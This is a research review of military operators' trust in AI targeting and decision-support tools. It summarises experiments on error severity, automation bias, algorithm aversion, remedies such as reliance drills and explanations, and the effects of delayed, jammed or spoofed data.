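#### Changing the harm

Few experiments vary the harm while holding the error rate fixed. Lushenko's survey of officers varied civilian deaths independently of precision, but the officers only read about outcomes and never saw a system make a mistake. A high death toll also doesn't necessarily mean a severe error, since an accurate strike on a real target can kill civilians.

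Freel and colleagues recruited 364 participants online and showed each one 14 images with labels from a supposed AI classifier. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social-media moderator protecting children. Some saw no errors, and the rest saw exactly one, a false positive that came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had already rated how severe the false positives were.

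Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.03 in the groups that saw severe errors and 3.27 in the groups that saw mild ones. When the error came on the last image, average trust was 2.72 after a severe error and 3.35 after a mild one. One participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The averages for severity are a little odd because they include control groups who saw no error. When the researchers excluded those groups, severity still lowered trust, but the extra loss of trust from a severe error at the end was not statistically significant. They also concluded that people were more sensitive in the military role, because pairs of groups differed significantly only in that role. This is weak evidence, since a clear difference in one setting and an unclear one in the other does not show that the settings differ. The setting also had no significant effect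 of its own in the main analysis.

Neither experiment tested how soldiers react when a system's errors differ in harm but not in number. This is a serious gap because error severity is the factor most likely to distinguish combat from the settings where researchers usually study trust.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared errors in high- and low-stakes settings, but the errors were a human expert's, so the study does not show how the severity of an AI's own errors affects trust in it. They had 166 people watch a technician perform a simulated ultrasound scan, and combined the results with an earlier experiment on academic advising. Errors lowered people's opinion of the expert by a similar amount in both fields, even though a medical mistake could do far more damage. Where AI was present, it provided the correction, and trust in it barely changed.

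#### Does severity justify less trust?

An operator who sees one error in 14 outputs learns very little about how often the system fails, because the true error rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about a third. This is equally true of severe and mild errors, so an operator who assumes a higher error rate because the error was severe is confusing how much harm an error does with how often errors occur.

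A severe error may still give an operator good reason to act differently. If it shows him that a mistaken strike would be worse than he had supposed, he should require more confidence before acting on a strike recommendation, but he has no reason to reject the same software when it only suggests where to point a camera.

The one exception is a severe error that shows the system fails in exactly the cases where failure does most harm, for instance by confusing ambulances with military trucks. The overall error rate would then be misleading, and the operator would be right to distrust the system for strikes near hospitals even if it performed well everywhere else. The operator can recognize such an error only by finding out what caused it.

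### Which part of the system gets the blame?

Operators often judge an error by how easy the task looked. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that trust falls when automation misses, or wrongly reports, a target that the operator finds easy to identify. Anthis and colleagues expected the same effect and tested it by placing the tool's errors on simple diagrams for some participants and on complex ones for others. Average bids were 23 and 25 cents, too close to show a real difference, but participants' expectations of how well AI would perform fell more after errors on simple diagrams. Similarly, an analyst who sees software miss a tank on open ground may say he thinks less of it but keep using it as before.

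Assigning blame is harder when several tools contribute to one result and the result comes late. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game and 26 civilian video-game players. Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend the player's carrier, and another how many to send to attack the enemy's. The final score appeared only when the game ended.

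Parakh and Feigh found that players moved towards more cautious strategies in the next game after heavy losses, but they found no reliable difference between the effects of mild losses and mild wins. Severity therefore seems to have changed behaviour, but the experiment did not hold the error rate fixed, and low scores were more common in the hardest games.

The players also tended to correct the wrong thing. The defensive adviser favoured sending aircraft immediately and in a batch, although players scored better when they sent defenders later and a few at a time. After a defeat, many left their defence as it was and delayed their attack instead. Parakh and Feigh infer misplaced blame from these changes in play, but a player who held aircraft back after a defeat may simply have been careful.

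Targeting staff use several tools and may wait days for results, so they can blame the wrong tool for an error. Suppose a strike hits a clinic because a map was out of date, and the damage report arrives three days later. The staff may lose trust in the image detector, the part of the system they see most, and reject good detections while still using the map. A record of which data and which tool supported each decision would let them trace the error before they decide what to distrust.

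#### One faulty drone among four

The opposite mistake is to spread blame too widely. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper describe a 2009 study by Keller and Rice in which one component's errors lowered people's trust in reliable components beside it. Researchers call this contagion or the pull-down effect. Because most earlier participants had been students, Mator and Piper helped design a test of the effect with experienced fighter pilots.

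In *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024), thirteen pilots each flew six cockpit-simulator scenarios with four drones. In four of the scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. The pilots had to report the fault and then choose one drone to strike a ground target.

The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, but it raised their workload because they had to keep watching it. The researchers had also given some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see if this helped pilots distinguish them, but it had no clear effect. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, told Dolan that a single experiment with such a small sample needs repeating. The fault was also mild and easy to see. A drone that fired at the wrong vehicle might have changed the pilots' view of all four.

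Operators are sometimes right to let distrust spread from one system to others. If four drones run the same software and it causes one to lag, the other three are likely to lag in the same conditions, so the pilot should trust them less. A lag caused by a damaged engine gives the pilot no such reason to doubt the others. Operators therefore need to consider whether failures could share a cause, just as they do when sensors agree. This is harder with decision-support software, because an analyst who sees a wrong label on a screen can't tell whether the camera, the model or the database produced it.

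### How trust recovers after an error

Lushenko writes that trust is "hard to gain and easy to lose", but his survey cannot show this because the officers rated separate systems and never used one over time. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives better evidence, from an experiment that measured how people adjusted their trust after each interaction with automation. Failures changed trust more than successes did. People also showed outcome bias, judging the automation partly by how things turned out and not only by the quality of its advice.

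A simple model shows what follows from the difference between failures and successes. Suppose each success raises an operator's trust by *g* points and each failure lowers it by *l* points. If the system is right a share *a* of the time, trust holds steady when the gains equal the losses:

*a* × *g* = (1 − *a*) × *l*, so *a* = *l* / (*l* + *g*).

The accuracy needed to maintain trust has the same form as the action threshold. If a failure removes nine times as much trust as a success adds, trust holds steady when the system is 90 per cent accurate, grows when it is more accurate and falls when it is less so. If severe failures remove 49 times as much trust as a success adds, the system has to be right 98 per cent of the time to keep trust steady. Real trust does not change in equal steps, and it has upper and lower limits, but the model explains how a fairly accurate system can lose its users.

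In an experiment described by Dreslin and Baweja, Yu and colleagues (2019) had 30 people inspect drinking glasses with a quality monitor whose accuracy ranged from 30 to 90 per cent. Trust began below the monitor's accuracy and moved closer to it with use, and it declined when accuracy was below about 70 per cent. In the model, a break-even point of 70 per cent gives a rough estimate that a failure lowered trust a little over twice as much as a success raised it. The faulty glasses harmed nobody, so the ratio could be much higher in combat.

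Time also helps trust recover. In the experiment by Freel and colleagues, average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. Several participants in the social-media role wrote that their initially poor opinion of the classifier improved as it kept getting images right. Participants in the military role who saw a severe first error more often wrote that they remained wary. The difference in average trust is small, though, and the researchers asked about trust immediately after the last image, so people who saw a late error had no time to recover from it and might have felt differently a day later.

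Earlier studies disagree about when errors damage trust most. Freel and colleagues cite one in which a robot's failure at the end of a task was most damaging and another in which severe errors at the beginning were. They also cite an experiment by Correia and colleagues in which a social robot's explanations did little to repair trust once its error had serious consequences. Yet in older work by Parasuraman and colleagues, people kept relying on an engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. These studies used different machines and tasks, and none measured an army unit's trust over months of use.

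A run of correct outputs reassures operators, but it is poor evidence that a rare fault has gone. If a system makes a severe error once in 1,000 outputs, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the next 100 will contain no such error, even if nobody has fixed the fault. An explanation of what caused the error, a correction, and a new test on the case that went wrong and similar ones would be better grounds for renewed trust.

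## Do military operators rely on AI too much or too little, and what corrects it?

Experiments with military personnel have found both too much and too little reliance on AI. Cadets identifying aircraft sometimes gave up a right answer because an AI contradicted it, while Israeli personnel judging proposed strikes were reluctant to follow AI, especially when collateral damage would be high. A remedy for one error can worsen the other, and some remedies raise the trust people report without improving their decisions.

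### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran the fullest test of over-reliance in a military group and found West Point cadets better calibrated than civilians. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger, all with some university education, from an earlier survey in nine countries.

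Participants used the wings, wing tips and tail to judge whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They practised on five untimed pictures with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more. After most answers they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers told them either that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. About half the advice was wrong under either description.

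To measure errors in using AI advice, the researchers took only the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

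The percentages in the last row are about double those in the second because they have a different denominator. The second row's totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong, but only half of those rounds had wrong advice that could mislead someone. The last row's 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. It uses only 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong.

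These rates understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer, because they include cases where the participant's first answer was already wrong. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the timed rounds were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the civilians'.

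The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. If half the advice was right, 44 per cent of all rounds means that participants kept their answers after nearly nine in ten right recommendations. Many of those answers must already have been right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The measure therefore gives little support to their conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups. The similar percentages also don't show that the groups were equally averse. Cadets probably had fewer wrong answers to correct, so they may have accepted correction more readily than civilians.

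Cadets also responded more than civilians to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing, while civilians changed about 11.5 per cent of answers in both cases. These figures combine AI and human advisers. The overall switching rate in the paper's summary tables is about twice the rate in its text, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

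Kahn and colleagues see this sensitivity to testing as a sign of justified confidence. The cadets responded reasonably to the only information they had, but the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A vendor's false claim of thorough testing might have influenced them just as much.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. They did not assign people to training at random, and the two groups differed in several other ways.

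One is skill at the task. The civilians' practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from a system they believe has been well tested. A gap remains in the regression after adjusting for practice scores, but a score out of five is a coarse measure of skill.

The cadets also scored higher on a combined index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41, against 0.25 for civilians). But in the regression, this index didn't detectably predict who would follow wrong advice. This weakens the case that lessons about AI explain the result, although other parts of a cadet's education might. Stated trust didn't predict the errors either, and the groups' average trust scores were almost the same (0.61 and 0.59).

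The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The researchers argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft doesn't require technical knowledge, but they accept that wider exposure to AI since 2022 explains part of the cadets' higher AI scores. That exposure, rather than the army, could also have taught the cadets that AI makes mistakes.

The cadet figure of 8.3 per cent is based on only 20 errors, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. The survey took about 12 minutes and earned the cadets a tiny amount of course credit, so nothing serious depended on their answers. A Modern War Institute essay argues that the legal and career consequences of a wrong choice push commanders towards deferring to AI, and the survey could not reproduce that pressure.

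The experiment also did not test missed alerts. When participants received no advice, they moved on to the next picture without a chance to reconsider. The experiment therefore measured only one half of automation bias and does not show whether cadets would notice a launcher that the software had failed to mark.

Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). A better test would be to give the training to a randomly chosen half of a group of soldiers and compare how the two halves handle right and wrong advice.

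### When a little knowledge increases reliance

The civilian data came from an earlier experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to be overconfident in it, and people who knew a lot to be more discerning.

With other factors held constant, people with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. A short introductory course could in principle move an operator from wariness to overconfidence.

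There are three reasons for caution. Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anyone about AI, so people with more background may have differed in other ways. Few people were at the expert end, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both AI knowledge questions fully correctly. Switching also does not always mean over-reliance, because half the advice was right.

A better measure is how often changing an answer improved it. Among people with low practice scores, about half of the changes prompted by AI advice corrected a wrong answer if the person had little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent if the person had a strong one. The remaining changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. People who knew more about AI therefore seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

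The cadets may also have been sensitive to testing because they were good at recognising aircraft and could be selective. In the earlier study, people with perfect practice scores switched about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 per cent for one still in testing, while people with low scores switched at much the same rate for both.

### Reluctance when a strike could kill civilians

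Research closer to real targeting has found the opposite problem, a reluctance to rely on AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes experiments with a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The 2,015 Israeli military personnel in the experiments showed strong algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

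Some of that caution could be sound. The more civilians a wrongful strike would kill, the more certain operators should be before acting, so they should reject some recommendations that they would accept if fewer civilians were at risk. Caution becomes aversion when operators reject AI advice but would accept equally reliable advice from a human analyst, or when they demand more certainty than the stakes require. Rejecting a machine's output is not always the cautious choice, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded a correct identification of an airliner in 1988.

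Civilians, by contrast, relied too much on AI in simulated life-or-death decisions. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds when it disagreed with them, even though the experimenters had warned them that its advice could be wrong. The advice was random. High stakes therefore do not affect everyone's reliance on AI in the same way, and an army cannot infer from either result how its own operators will behave.

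### Time pressure and workload

Combat also limits the time to judge advice. In the nine-country experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both shorter deadlines and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, and they always came last. Relying more on advice when the picture is poor can be sensible, so the increase is not clear evidence of bias.

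Medical experiments better isolate the effect of time pressure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated values from tissue images with AI help. Their average reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, while their confidence barely changed. People in a hurry may therefore rely more on a system without feeling less sure of themselves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found that pathologists relied more on AI under time pressure, although automation bias in its purest form occurred only about 7 per cent of the time. They were more inclined to resist advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right.

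*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used the two measures from Schemmer and colleagues, which record how often people accept a needed correction and how often they keep a right answer. Both fell under time pressure. The authors attribute this to greater reliance on AI, but that alone should have raised the first measure. A fall in both suggests that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

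When participants stood to lose money, they spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, but they used the advice less appropriately. A commander who only reminds staff how much is at stake may therefore slow their decisions without improving them.

Workload limits how much an operator can check. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles, 80 in clear weather and 20 in fog. It gets 4 wrong in clear weather and 12 wrong in fog, so 84 labels are right. An operator has time to check 20 labels and corrects every error he finds among them. If he chose the 20 at random, he would catch about 3 errors and finish with about 87 right labels. If he knew that the software struggled in fog and checked those 20, he would catch 12 and finish with 96. A general warning to be careful wouldn't help him choose which labels to check.

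Operators can come to rely too much on a very reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. After an operator has checked hundreds of outputs and found no errors, another check seems like a waste of time, especially when a queue is building up.

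### Training on known failures

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. One makes people weigh the evidence themselves, and the other helps them judge the system's reliability. Training on known failures belongs mainly to the second kind, as do the confidence displays covered in a later section.

The fog example shows why such training should raise accuracy, but there is little direct evidence from soldiers. The West Point cadets' military education was much broader than a course on one system's faults, and the experiment did not isolate its effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a civilian experiment with a more useful design, which gave some users a description of the AI's failure patterns and compared how many errors they and other users detected. A military version could describe the conditions in which a detector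 fails, then test operators in both those conditions and ordinary ones to see whether they had learned when to distrust the detector or were simply rejecting more of its outputs in all conditions.

In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) argue that operators also need to learn about their own tendency to trust machines too much. They cite research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and followed other cars more closely. Their proposals include monitoring operators as well as software, and introducing AI in training before it is used in operations. These ideas are sensible, but the evidence comes mostly from driving and aviation, so it doesn't show how much teaching operators about this tendency would improve targeting decisions.

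### Deciding before seeing the advice

Of the remedies here, asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's has the clearest support for improving decisions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built it into a face-matching test because their earlier work had found that it increased accuracy. People have to examine the evidence before the AI's answer can influence what they look for.

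The West Point cadets all decided before seeing the AI's answer, and this safeguard may partly explain their low error rate. Maven's analysts see the software's box from the start, so they might follow wrong labels more often than the cadets did, even with the same training.

People who decide before seeing the AI's advice become attached to their first answers. If the pathologists' reluctance to accept contradictory advice is typical, deciding first could reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. It also takes time, and it's impossible during the initial search, because detectors are meant to scan more objects than people can. A targeting staff could use it later. The software would point to an object without naming it, and the analyst would record a label before seeing the software's.

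### Explanations

Explanations have no consistent effect on accuracy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. If the AI labels an object "launcher, because of the raised tube" and marks the tube, an analyst can check the image for it. A fluent paragraph about enemy movements may only make the label seem better supported. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from other research. The most effective designs prompted people to verify outputs independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could encourage misplaced trust.

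*AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on educational tutoring, found that wrong AI suggestions led people to make more wrong decisions than people without AI, whether the suggestions came as labels alone, written reasoning or highlighted text. Expertise gave limited protection. When the AI gave only a label, tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent for other participants.

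The Israeli experiments are more encouraging. According to the abstract, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. More approvals alone would not show that decisions had improved.

Many studies of AI explanations measure only the trust people report. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a study for a research programme of the Pentagon's DARPA agency, asked 263 civilians to make medical triage choices and then rate a simulated decision-maker. Some saw explanations of its choices, some could open them with a button, and some had none. People without explanations tended to report lower trust, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The study did not measure accuracy because the programme deals with choices on which trusted experts disagree.

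Agreement had a clearer effect. When the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. This is risky when there is a right answer, because people may give the most trust to a system that shares their mistakes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found this problem among teams answering quiz questions with AI help. Teams missed only 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice overall, but 64.5 per cent when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. An analyst who believes that a building is a barracks needs an explanation that could prove him wrong, such as the date of the map on which the label was based.

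### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

Developers can use the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) to score how well a system informs its users. The checklist is based on the standards that US intelligence agencies apply to human analysts' reports. It covers nine qualities, each scored from 1 to 4, including whether the system identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty, considers alternatives and explains its logic. Salehi and colleagues tested whether designing software to score well would raise users' trust, and also measured their performance.

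In one study, 146 US airport security officers judged whether each of 80 pairs of faces showed the same person. Half the officers used a basic version of an AI matching tool. The others used a version designed to score highly, which displayed the AI's confidence and offered further details about the system.

| Officers' results | Basic version | High-scoring version |
|---|---|---|
| MAST rating, out of 36 | 21.0 | 26.5 |
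| Trust, on one standard questionnaire | 4.18 | 4.62 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 77% |
| Average time per decision | 11.3 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

The increases in trust on this questionnaire and in decision time were statistically significant, but the increase in accuracy was not. A second trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. The AI alone was right on more than 95 per cent of the 40 easy pairs and about 60 per cent of the 40 hard ones, or about 78 per cent overall. Officers with either version did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer, so the extra information had not made them good at catching the AI's errors.

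A smaller test with 23 intelligence analysts also found no improvement in performance. Those given the high-scoring version of a text-summarising tool wrote reports that earned slightly lower marks, though the difference could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that the scorecard can raise stated trust, and it may help buyers see what information a product provides, but a high score is not evidence that operators will make better decisions.

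In his Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, Thompson (2021) explains in general terms how trust in an AI can fail to match its performance. Only what he calls rational factors connect trust to how trustworthy the AI is. Emotional and social factors can raise trust without any change in the system, and that added trust is unjustified. Thompson was looking for ways to disrupt an adversary's human-machine teams, but a polished interface could produce the same unjustified trust among a force's own operators.

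### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose reliance drills, in which an organisation secretly inserts mistakes into an AI's output to see whether users reject them, much as companies send fake scam emails to their own staff. They define over-reliance as following AI on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, so organisers need to choose errors that a competent operator could catch without the AI.

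Under the proposal, organisers decide what kind of error to insert and assess the danger before they run the drill. Afterwards they check that no inserted error has caused harm, debrief the users, and give warnings or further training to those who missed errors. If many people fail, the organisation may need to change the process or withdraw the system. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make staff anxious or too distrustful of AI, and that in settings such as nuclear command they belong only in a training environment. Drills should also be kept out of live strike decisions, where one forgotten false label could kill people.

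Hunter and colleagues present no trial results, so the effect of drills on accuracy is unknown. In principle, drills could counter the complacency that a reliable system creates, because operators would see errors more often without the system becoming less reliable.

Their design needs two additions for military use. If every test item is wrong, an operator who rejects everything will pass, so organisers should also include correct outputs that look surprising and count how many the operator rejects. They should also remove some correct alerts to see whether operators find targets the software has not marked.

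A perfect score on a short drill is weak evidence that an operator is vigilant. If a drill contains ten inserted errors, an operator who misses a quarter of all errors still has about a 6 per cent chance of catching all ten. With 30 inserted errors, the chance of catching them all falls to about 1 in 5,600. Few operators could face that many in one session, so a unit would have to spread drills over months and vary the errors to keep people from learning to recognise the test.

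## What happens to trust when communications are slow, broken or deceived?

An operator who knows a detector's weaknesses can still make mistakes if its data are late, incomplete or false. The software may correctly label a truck that drove off two minutes ago. The screen often looks the same as when everything works, so the operator has no reason to trust it less.

### From the sensor to the screen

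Suppose a drone photographs a moving truck. The drone takes 3 seconds to compress the picture, and a busy satellite link takes another 20 to deliver it. Fusion software at headquarters combines reports from several sensors into one track for each object, and it takes 10 seconds to match the truck with a radar contact. A model then takes 2 seconds to label the truck, and the map redraws 5 seconds later. With these illustrative figures, the observation is 40 seconds old when the analyst first sees the icon, even if the map is marked "updated now".

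Those 40 seconds are the data age, the time since the observation on which an output rests. Network engineers call it the age of information. It keeps growing until a newer report arrives. If a sensor reports every *T* seconds and each report takes *D* seconds to reach the screen, the data age climbs from *D* to *D* + *T* and then drops back, so it averages *D* + *T*/2. If only a share *s* of the reports gets through, and the losses are random, the average becomes

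*D* + *T*(2 − *s*) / (2*s*).

If a position report is sent every 60 seconds and takes 10 seconds to arrive, the information on the map is on average 40 seconds old when every report arrives and 100 seconds old when half of them are lost. The reports that do arrive still take 10 seconds, so an operator who judges the link by its delay would not notice the change. Sending reports more often helps only if the link has spare capacity. Otherwise, new reports queue behind old ones and the information on the whole map gets older.

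The table sets out what each kind of fault does to the output and how much of it the operator can see.

| Fault | Effect on the output | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The label may be right, but the position is old | A normal icon, unless the screen gives the time of the observation |
| Lost messages | Objects are missing or frozen at their last reported position | Often nothing, because a gap in the data looks like empty ground |
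| Low capacity | Fewer reports and coarser pictures, so more wrong labels | Blurred video, if the operator opens it; the label itself looks normal |
| Jamming | Late or missing reports, or no satellite navigation | A dead video feed is obvious, but a thinner flow of reports is not |
| False signals | Objects in the wrong place, or objects that do not exist | Nothing, because the false data look current and complete |

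Unlike ordinary network faults, jamming happens when and where the enemy chooses. Data will therefore tend to be worst where the fighting is, and a network's average performance overstates what operators will have when they most need it. In Ukraine, both armies routinely jam drones' radio links and satellite navigation, so a force that expects to fight a similar enemy cannot treat these faults as rare.

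False signals are the hardest fault to catch. If an enemy transmits fake satellite-navigation signals, a drone can miscalculate its own position and therefore the position of everything it detects. A second drone that relies on the same signals may make the same error.

### How far can a target move before the operator acts?

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second must be within 75 metres of where a sensor detected it 5 seconds ago. After 40 seconds, it could be up to 600 metres away. The area it could be in grows with the square of the data's age, so it is 64 times as large after 40 seconds as after 5 (about 113 hectares, against 1.8). If the vehicle has to stay on one straight road, the stretch to search is only eight times as long.

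A larger circle also contains more vehicles that an operator could mistake for the target. If there are 20 similar vehicles per square kilometre, the small circle contains on average about 0.35 of them and the large one about 23. If the operator sends a second drone to the old position and finds a matching truck, there is a fair chance that it is the right one after 5 seconds, but very little chance after 40.

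US ground troops in Iraq in 2003 saw fresh and old data on the same map. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the army's tracking system updated users' own positions within 10 to 15 seconds, while the positions of other friendly forces took several minutes to update. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second covers 2.7 kilometres in three minutes. A driver who saw his own icon move as he moved could easily have assumed the rest of the map was just as current.

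Old data about a building is dangerous because the building's use may have changed even though its position has not, as the outdated target record behind the Minab strike showed.

### What an average accuracy figure hides

Suppose a system's target reports are right 95 per cent of the time when they rest on fresh data and 70 per cent when they rest on stale data, and 30 per cent of the data are stale. The system's average accuracy is

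0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 = 87.5 per cent.

An operator who knows only the average will trust stale reports 17.5 percentage points too much and fresh ones 7.5 points too little. The action threshold determines which error does more harm. The table gives the expected loss from 100 reports for two commanders, counting each missed target as a loss of 1.

| | Threshold of 0.80 | Threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
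| Loss from each wrongful strike | 4 | 9 |
| Decision if the commander knows only the average | Strike all 100 | Strike none |
| Expected loss | 50 | 87.5 |
| Decision if the commander knows which reports are stale | Strike the 70 fresh ones | Strike the 70 fresh ones |
| Expected loss | 35 | 52.5 |

The same missing information leads one commander to strike too often and the other to strike too rarely. Marking each report as fresh or stale would cut the first commander's loss by 30 per cent and the second's by 40 per cent, without any improvement to the model.

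Average accuracy also changes with the network. If jamming doubles the stale share to 60 per cent, accuracy falls to 80 per cent although the software is the same. Operators who trained on a range with good links, where nearly every report was fresh, will expect the system to be right 95 per cent of the time.

### Experiments on delay and lost contact

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested how people use a slightly out-of-date map when deciding whom to shoot. In a simple computer simulation for Canada's defence research agency, volunteers played an infantry soldier guarding a checkpoint. They could call up a hand-held map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. In a first experiment with 24 people, the map helped them shoot more enemies and fewer friends than they did without it.

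In a second experiment, also with 24 people, the dots lagged 10 seconds behind the soldiers' real positions in two of the four rounds. The volunteers still shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friendly soldiers than when the map was current. Telling them about the lag made no detectable difference.

A likely reason is that users treated a missing dot as a sign of an enemy. A soldier walks about 15 metres in 10 seconds, so his dot trails behind him and he appears on the map as an unmarked figure. Even a user who knows the map is 10 seconds old can't tell from that where the dot should be.

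The volunteers were agency staff, students and people from local universities. They all experienced the unannounced lag before the announced one, so habits from one round may have carried over to the next. But their errors fell back to the original level once the map was current again, which suggests that the lag caused the increase. The second experiment had no round without a map, so it did not test whether a late map is worse than none.

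People notice much shorter delays when they control something directly. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), ten people drove a mobile robot in a civilian task with delays of up to half a second. They first slowed down significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds, and their driving became less accurate as the delay grew. Delay can also disrupt conversation. *Understanding the Impact of Communication Delays on Distributed Team Interaction* found that teams took longer over a task with a delay of 800 milliseconds but were no less accurate. At 1,600 milliseconds, team members shared less information and felt more frustrated. This result is worrying for a targeting staff because a colleague's passing remark may expose a mistake.

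These two studies mainly measured performance, not trust in a machine. They also involved delays that people can feel. A driver notices a half-second delay because the robot responds late, and he can slow down. An analyst looking at a map gets no such cue when the data are 40 seconds old.

#### Three minutes without an answer

A complete loss of contact is easier to notice, but people may blame the wrong thing for it. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people, 20 of them members of the public, to search a mock building for gas leaks with two wheeled robots. Half of the inspection points needed a robot's help, which participants requested on a tablet. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes but continued their own rounds, while the tablet showed a message about a possible communications problem.

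*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), which analyses the same experiment, reports that average trust afterwards was 60.5 per cent among people who had lost contact and 81.1 per cent among the others. Trust in the first group had fallen from 73.3 per cent, but that decline was not statistically significant, so the gap between the groups at the end is the firmer result.

Some loss of trust was reasonable, because a robot that cannot receive a call is less useful. But participants also rated the robots' integrity lower than the other group did, despite having read that the link might be at fault. Soldiers could make the same mistake with a detector on a bad network. They might keep distrusting it after the link recovers, or look for faults in the model when the problem is the radio.

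### When operators suspect that the data are false

If operators don't notice false data, they trust the output too much. If they learn that an enemy has attacked the system, they may also stop trusting its good outputs. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) studied the second reaction in 40 US Air Force officers and officer cadets.

The participants directed simulated aircraft against an attacking force. They could accept the software's recommendations or give their own orders, which took more mouse clicks. Before the last session, half read that an information attack had recently disabled the system and that its recommendations might now be unreliable. In each half, some had a light workload and others had about two and a half times as many aircraft to deal with.

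| Group (ten people each) | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, light workload | 4.7 | 82% |
| No warning, heavy workload | 4.9 | 84% |
| Warning, light workload | 3.5 | 42% |
| Warning, heavy workload | 3.4 | 62% |

Daly had no means of tampering with the software, so the warning alone caused acceptance to fall by about half under a light workload. An enemy could gain a good deal by convincing operators that it had corrupted their data, even if it had not. Daly suggests using this effect against an adversary, whose staff would decide more slowly if they doubted their own computers.

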